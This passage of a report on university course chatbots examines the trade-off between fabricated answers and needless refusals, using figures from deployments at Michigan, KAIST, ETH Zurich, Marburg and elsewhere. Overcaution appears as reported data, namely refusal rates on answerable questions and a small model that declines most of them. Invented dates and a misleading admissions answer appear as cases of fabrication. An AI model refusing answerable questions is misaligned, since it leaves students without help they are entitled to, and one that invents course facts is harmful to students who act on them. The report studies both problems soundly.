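- The needless-refusal rate is the number of refused answerable questions divided by all answerable questions. It is 1/60, or about 2%, without the instruction and 23/60, or about 38%, with it.

Accuracy is the same with and without the instruction, but the chatbot produces almost nine times as many fabrications without it, and with it refuses more than a third of the questions it could have answered. Under one of the penalty schemes that Kalai and colleagues propose, which deducts three points for each fabrication, the chatbot scores −8 without the instruction and 61 with it.

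Accuracy also depends on the mix of questions. If only 10 of 100 questions were unanswerable and the chatbot behaved the same way on each kind, its accuracy would be about 84% without the instruction and 58% with it. The instruction would then seem to be a mistake, even though it would still cut fabrications by about three quarters. The university should therefore report results for answerable and unanswerable questions separately, and use students' real questions to estimate how common each kind is.

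Small tests can't rule out rare errors. Even if the chatbot invented nothing in reply to the 40 unanswerable questions, its true fabrication rate on such questions could still be about 7%.

The same replies can be used to test a warning system. Suppose, again with invented figures, that an entailment check flags 80% of fabricated answers and 10% of correct ones. If 30 of 1,000 answers were fabricated and the rest were correct, it would flag 24 fabricated answers and 97 correct ones. About four in five warnings would be false alarms. Students might learn to ignore the warnings, which work only if students then check the answers themselves.

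### The cost of refusing more often

Kortemeyer describes the same trade-off at ETH Zurich, where each course can have its own chatbot. Telling the chatbot to reply "I don't know" when the documents contain nothing relevant keeps hallucinations low but may make the chatbot less useful. Kortemeyer bases this on observation in practice and gives no measurements.

Jill Watson's early history illustrates the trade-off between leaving questions unanswered and giving wrong answers. The 2016 version answered only when its confidence was above 97%. Goel (2020), in *AI-Powered Learning*, reports that in spring 2017 it answered about 20% of questions, and about 80% of its answers were correct. Out of 100 questions, that is about 16 right answers, 4 wrong ones and 80 left unanswered. By fall 2019, a new version answered about 96% of questions, and about 86% of its answers were correct, which gives roughly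 83 right answers, 13 wrong ones and 4 left unanswered. A larger share of the new version's answers were correct, but it gave about three times as many wrong answers because it answered so many more questions.

A chatbot can avoid some needless refusals without fabricating more answers. CourseChat reports a gap in the evidence when no passage scores above its relevance threshold. In a test of 400 conversation turns, it found no match 93 times. Twelve of these were deliberate, because the test had restricted the chatbot to one part of the course, and 15 were follow-ups to quiz questions. The other 66 covered 24 topics, and clearer search terms found evidence on 19 of them. Searching again with other words from the student's question found evidence for 11 of the 24 original questions without lowering the threshold.

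## What students and staff notice in live courses

When an automatic check misses a wrong date, only the student or the course staff can catch it. Researchers who ran chatbots for real students looked for errors in logs, student ratings, surveys and staff reviews. Nearly all of these chatbots had access to the course documents and ran on models from 2023 or 2024. The findings are therefore weak evidence of how often a current general-purpose chatbot invents a date, but they help show who notices when a chatbot is wrong.

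### The Michigan deployment of 2023

The University of Michigan web systems course whose instructors later rated ChatGPT against course chatbots released its first chatbot in fall 2023. *A Custom Generative AI Chatbot as a Course Resource* (Ai, Baveja and colleagues, 2024) describes that release. The course's 703 students could use the chatbot for two and a half weeks while they built a small distributed system. It ran on GPT-4 and, for each question, retrieved up to four of 883 documents, which included parts of the project specification and old forum threads.

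The researchers prompted the chatbot to say it didn't know rather than make up an answer. How often it refused depended on the temperature, a setting that controls how random its word choice is. It refused too often at low temperatures, so the researchers set the temperature to 1.2 on a scale from 0 to 2. They don't report whether this also made the chatbot answer questions it should have refused.

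After the project, each group of students could earn credit by copying three exchanges into a survey and marking whether each reply was correct and helpful. This produced 834 valid exchanges from 289 surveys. Most groups had used the chatbot at least four times and chose which exchanges to submit, so these aren't a random sample of its replies.

Instructors then reviewed 263 of the interactions and judged 92.0% of the replies correct and 84.8% helpful, but students had marked 27.4% of these replies as incorrect.

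### Did students catch 96.3% of the wrong answers?

Ai and colleagues report that students correctly identified 96.3% of the incorrect replies, but this percentage is inconsistent with their other figures. They conclude that hallucination was not a barrier to learning.

If students had caught 96.3% of the 8.0% of replies that were wrong, the rightly flagged replies would make up 7.7% of the total. But the paper also states that 80.6% of the replies that students marked as incorrect were in fact correct. That leaves 19.4% of 27.4%, or only 5.3% of the total, as rightly flagged. Converting the percentages to whole replies gives these counts:

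| Instructors' verdict | Students marked it incorrect | Students did not | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong | 14 | 7 | 21 |
| Correct | 58 | 184 | 242 |
| Total | 72 | 191 | 263 |

On these counts, students caught 14 of the 21 wrong replies, or 67%. No whole number of replies out of 21 gives the published 96.3%, but 184 out of 191 does, so that figure is probably the share of unflagged replies that were correct, rather than the share of wrong replies that students caught. The same mistake would explain the paper's claim that students agreed with the instructors on 94.2% of the unhelpful replies. From the counts behind that claim, students appear to have caught 29 of 40, or 73%.

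The students still did much better than chance. They flagged 67% of the wrong replies but only 24% of the correct ones, and only 3.7% of the replies they didn't flag were wrong. But there were only 21 wrong replies, so the true share that students catch could be anywhere from about 45% to 83%.

For exam dates, even 67% may be too high. A student who follows bad programming advice often finds out within minutes, when the program fails a test, but a wrong exam date gives no such signal until the exam. These students also knew the chatbot was experimental, and the survey asked them to judge its replies, which students don't normally do.

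Student complaints are also an unreliable measure of errors. A university that counted every reply students marked "incorrect" as an error would have estimated an error rate of 27.4% instead of 8.0%, and would still have missed a third of the real errors. Ai and colleagues suggest that students sometimes misunderstood the assignment or distrusted the chatbot. Some also marked replies as unhelpful because they had wanted finished code.

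### The comparison with ChatGPT

The instructors also sent several student questions from each category to ChatGPT Pro, which also ran on GPT-4, and gave one overall verdict on its replies in each category. They added text from the project specification where they thought it necessary, so ChatGPT didn't always answer without course documents.

| Category | Course chatbot: replies reviewed | Correct | Helpful | ChatGPT helpful? |
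| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Project specification | 38 | 94.7% | 86.8% | No |
| Design | 49 | 87.8% | 79.6% | No |
| Debugging | 30 | 100% | 90.0% | Yes |
| Concepts | 36 | 97.2% | 91.7% | Yes |
| Explaining test cases | 15 | 80.0% | 73.3% | No |
| Setup and tools | 5 | 80.0% | 80.0% | Yes |
| Implementation and code | 68 | 92.7% | 86.8% | Only on general questions |

(The categories add up to 241 replies, and the paper doesn't account for the other 22.)

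ChatGPT was helpful when a question needed only programming knowledge, but not when the answer depended on what this course required. When asked "how should I start the project?", it gave generic advice to draw up a budget and assemble a team. Another student had asked what the program should do when no jobs were left. The instructors gave ChatGPT this question with about half of the specification, but it still discussed general design options without settling what the project required. Attaching a document doesn't guarantee a specific answer, although a current model would probably make better use of the text.

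The survey had no category for course logistics. The closest was questions about the specification, which are also about what one course requires. ChatGPT did poorly on those.

### How often students ask about logistics

The best count comes from KAIST, a university in South Korea. In *A Large-Scale Real-World Evaluation of an LLM-Based Virtual Teaching Assistant*, Kweon, Nam and colleagues (2025) describe a chatbot they ran for 14 weeks in fall 2024 in a graduate AI programming course with 477 students. The chatbot used GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, and its logs contain 3,869 questions with their replies.

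Logistics questions, meaning those about how the course was run, made up 9.7% of the total, or about 375. A year earlier, students in the same course asked human staff 144 questions on an online forum, and about 22 of those (15.3%) were about logistics. The number of logistics questions therefore rose about 17-fold, even though their share fell. Students may have asked more of them elsewhere, because the course directed critical and grade-related questions to live sessions and an online forum.

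The chatbot's prompt contained the current date and a schedule of classes for each of 16 weeks. A student who asked what week 6 covered, or what the class had done last week, could get an answer even if the search found nothing. This is an easy safeguard for facts that fit on one page, but staff have to keep them current.

The published prompt tells the model to answer any course-related question and lets it ignore the retrieved passages, but doesn't tell it to say when it doesn't have the answer. The schedule in the template lists classes but no project deadlines, so the model would still depend on the search to answer a question about a deadline.

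Kweon and colleagues surveyed students about problems with the chatbot and counted only the responses of those who had used it at least five times. Of these 128 students, 10 reported hallucinated or incorrect answers, 8 reported trouble getting course-related content, and 69 reported no issues. The researchers also stored every reply with the passages behind it, so they could have checked the roughly 375 logistics answers, but they don't report doing so.

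The count of ten students doesn't give an error rate, since each may have seen one wrong answer or twenty. A student who believed a wrong date would have reported no issues. The survey also left out the 107 students who had tried the chatbot fewer than five times. Those students' ratings of its helpfulness fell from 3.72 before the course to 3.26 after it, on a scale from 1 to 5, and some of them may have stopped using it because of a bad answer.

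### Reading a sample of the logs

*Investigating Student Interaction Patterns with Large Language Model-Powered Course Assistants* (Liu, Hoang and colleagues, 2025) covers 12,060 conversations from three computer science courses at the Colorado School of Mines in spring 2024. The course assistant also ran on GPT-4 with retrieval. The researchers read a sample of 200 conversations per course themselves and judged 92.33% of the replies correct and helpful, 5.5% unhelpful or off the point, and 2.17% wrong. They are all current or former employees of the company behind the assistant, so a review by outsiders would be more convincing.

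An error rate of 2.17% is 13 errors in a sample of 600, but students asked more than 20,000 questions that semester, so at the same rate they would have received over 400 wrong answers. The errors in the sample were calculation mistakes or misunderstood concepts, and apparently none was an invented date. Liu and colleagues sorted conversations into homework, practice and general use, so it is unclear how many questions about logistics the sample contained.

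About 31% of conversations in their logs ended after a single exchange, but a conversation's length is a poor guide to whether the chatbot answered correctly. A student who asks for the midterm date may leave after one exchange because the chatbot gave the right date, or because it invented one and the student believed it.

Other studies relied on what students remembered. *Battling Botpoop using GenAI for Higher Education* (Thway, Recatala-Gomez and colleagues, 2024) describes Professor Leodar, a chatbot for a data science course at Nanyang Technological University in Singapore. It ran on GPT-4 and later on Claude 3, and its prompt covered administrative questions. In one semester, 154 users asked it 12,334 questions. The researchers surveyed 34 students, nearly all of whom were positive, and held focus groups with 15. One focus group participant said, "I usually get the right answers."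 The researchers did not count how many answers were correct or how many questions were about logistics.

The newest of these chatbots, Beacon, uses GPT-OSS-120B, a model that OpenAI released for anyone to download. In *Reducing Barriers to Academic Support*, Gray and Hobbs (2026) had 15 computing students at a British university try Beacon on six set tasks, and four lecturers reviewed it. Because the researchers chose the tasks and this wasn't a live course, the study can't show how often students ask about logistics. In questionnaires and interviews, students reported occasional inaccuracies and hallucinations, especially when the teaching materials lacked the necessary context. One student complained that Beacon was "very rigid" and became "slightly useless" when a question went beyond the module.

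| Study | Record | Logistics questions | How researchers looked for failures |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ai and colleagues | 834 exchanges chosen by students | No separate category | Instructors reviewed 263 |
| Kweon and colleagues | 3,869 exchanges | 9.7% | Survey of frequent users |
| Liu and colleagues | 12,060 conversations | No separate category | Researchers read 600 |
| Thway and colleagues | 12,334 questions | Not counted | Survey and focus groups |
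| Gray and Hobbs | Set tasks for 15 students | Not applicable | Questionnaires and interviews |

Only the two studies in which people read the replies produced an error rate, and neither gives a separate rate for logistics.

### How Marcel shows and records a refusal

Marcel, the chatbot for applicants to a data science master's program at Marburg University in Germany, makes its refusals easy to recognize. When the retrieved pages don't contain the answer, it is prompted to apologize and repeat what it has no information about. When one user asked whether they could submit an English test result after the deadline, Marcel replied that it had no information about submitting these scores late. This is more useful than "I don't know" because it shows the user that Marcel understood the question. The website normally lists the source pages under each answer but hides them after a refusal, so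 links can't make an empty reply look well supported.

Staff can read full conversations and ratings on an administrator's page. Finding the refusals automatically takes some care, because many of Marcel's refusals start with "Unfortunately", but so did the answer "Unfortunately, an IELTS score of 6.5 is not enough". For their tests, the developers therefore had a language model sort replies into answers and non-answers.

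These tests used 95 questions based on emails that students had sent to the university. The answers to 76 of them were on the university's web pages. The table shows how often each model answered those 76 and declined the other 19.

| Model | Answered the answerable questions | Declined the unanswerable ones |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 44% | 91% |
| Llama 3.1 70B (the compressed version that Marcel uses) | 80% | 63% |
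| Gemma 3 27B | 88% | 68% |
| Gemma 3 27B with perfect retrieval | 91% | 93% |

The smallest model was the safest on the unanswerable questions, but it failed to answer more than half of the others. The last row supports the earlier finding that near-miss passages make a model more likely to answer when it shouldn't. Perfect retrieval presumably returned nothing when no page had the answer, and the same model then declined far more often.

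The test also suggests that *Marcel*'s developers can find only some of the gaps in the university's website by looking at refusals. The deployed model tried to answer 37% of the unanswerable questions, and those replies look like any other answer in a log.

Staff who read whole conversations can find some of these errors. One user asked whether the program required English, and Marcel replied that applicants needed level B1 or C1, "depending on the specific circumstances". The program actually requires either C1 English or B1 English with advanced German. When the user asked what the circumstances were, Marcel gave information about moving into an apartment. This is the closest these studies come to documenting a chatbot misleading someone about a university requirement, although nothing shows that the user acted on the answer.

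### Why a wrong answer can seem trustworthy

A chatbot's conversational style can make its errors harder to notice. Liao and Sundar, in *Chat but Verify*, told 477 people they were helping to test a new AI health assistant. Each person sent it one question from a prepared list and received false information in either a more or a less conversational style. People who got the more conversational reply found it more credible. The researchers' explanation is that a conversational style makes people less likely to think of the chatbot as a machine with a machine's limits.

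The experiment also compared giving people no prompt to check the reply with three kinds of prompt: a small warning icon, a button they had to click, and a button they could choose to click. According to the Penn State article *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026), the warning icon alone wasn't enough to lower trust, which fell only among people who clicked a button. Nearly half of those given the choice clicked, and these people may have been more skeptical from the start.

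Every reply in the experiment was false, so the experiment can't show whether a conversational style makes people worse at telling true answers from false ones or just more trusting of both. It was also about health, which people may already know something about, whereas a student who asks when the midterm is usually has no reason to doubt any plausible date.

Many university chatbots rely on the kind of general warning that did little here. Marcel displays "Double-check important info" below the message box, and the assistant at the Colorado School of Mines warns that its responses may be incorrect. A link to the right page of the syllabus protects students better than a general warning if they open it.

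Not all students will check a chatbot's answers. Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, found that some users always fact-checked the answers while others never did. They also found that a warmer chatbot made users more likely to agree with its wrong answers. People who consulted additional AI sources were more accurate, but this can't help if none of those sources has the syllabus.

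### Questions the university never sees

A university's logs cover only its own chatbot. At KAIST, 237 of the 472 students who consented to the study never used the course chatbot, and 59 students asked 78% of the questions. Course staff can't tell from the logs whether the others asked a classmate, read the syllabus or used ChatGPT. Staff have no record of any ChatGPT conversations, though OpenAI may.

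Many students use other chatbots. Before trying Beacon, only a quarter of the students said they never used generative AI for programming tasks, and some of the others used it to clarify assignments. Some students in Singapore checked Professor Leodar's answers against other chatbots. Applicants may also have a reason to prefer them. Times Higher Education's *Indifferent responses to student enquiries ‘costing enrolments’* (2026) reports on a "mystery shopper" study in which applicants to UK and Australian universities generally had a better experience with ChatGPT than with the universities, though a good experience doesn't guarantee that details such as deadlines are correct.

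Students may turn to another chatbot when the university's own refuses to answer. In the Beacon study, a student and a lecturer both expected impatient students to switch to a mainstream chatbot. If Beacon declined to give a date and ChatGPT then invented one, the university's log would contain only Beacon's correct refusal.

There appears to be no survey of how often chatbots give students wrong course dates, and no documented case of a student who missed an exam because of one. Warnings are easier to find. CNA's *After gaokao, experts warn against overreliance on AI for university applications* (2026) reports that in June 2026 Chinese education experts cautioned that overreliance on AI tools could lead to ill-informed choices of university. Their warning is about advice and doesn't establish that any student received a false date or requirement.

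The lack of reported cases is weak evidence that the problem is rare. A student who misses an exam may not want to tell the lecturer that the date came from ChatGPT, and one who discovers the mistake in time has little reason to report it. Asking students whether a chatbot has ever misled them would also miss the errors they never noticed. A better method would be to ask students, shortly before the midterm, to submit any conversation in which a chatbot answered a question about the course. Staff could then compare the replies with the syllabus and warn anyone who had the wrong date.
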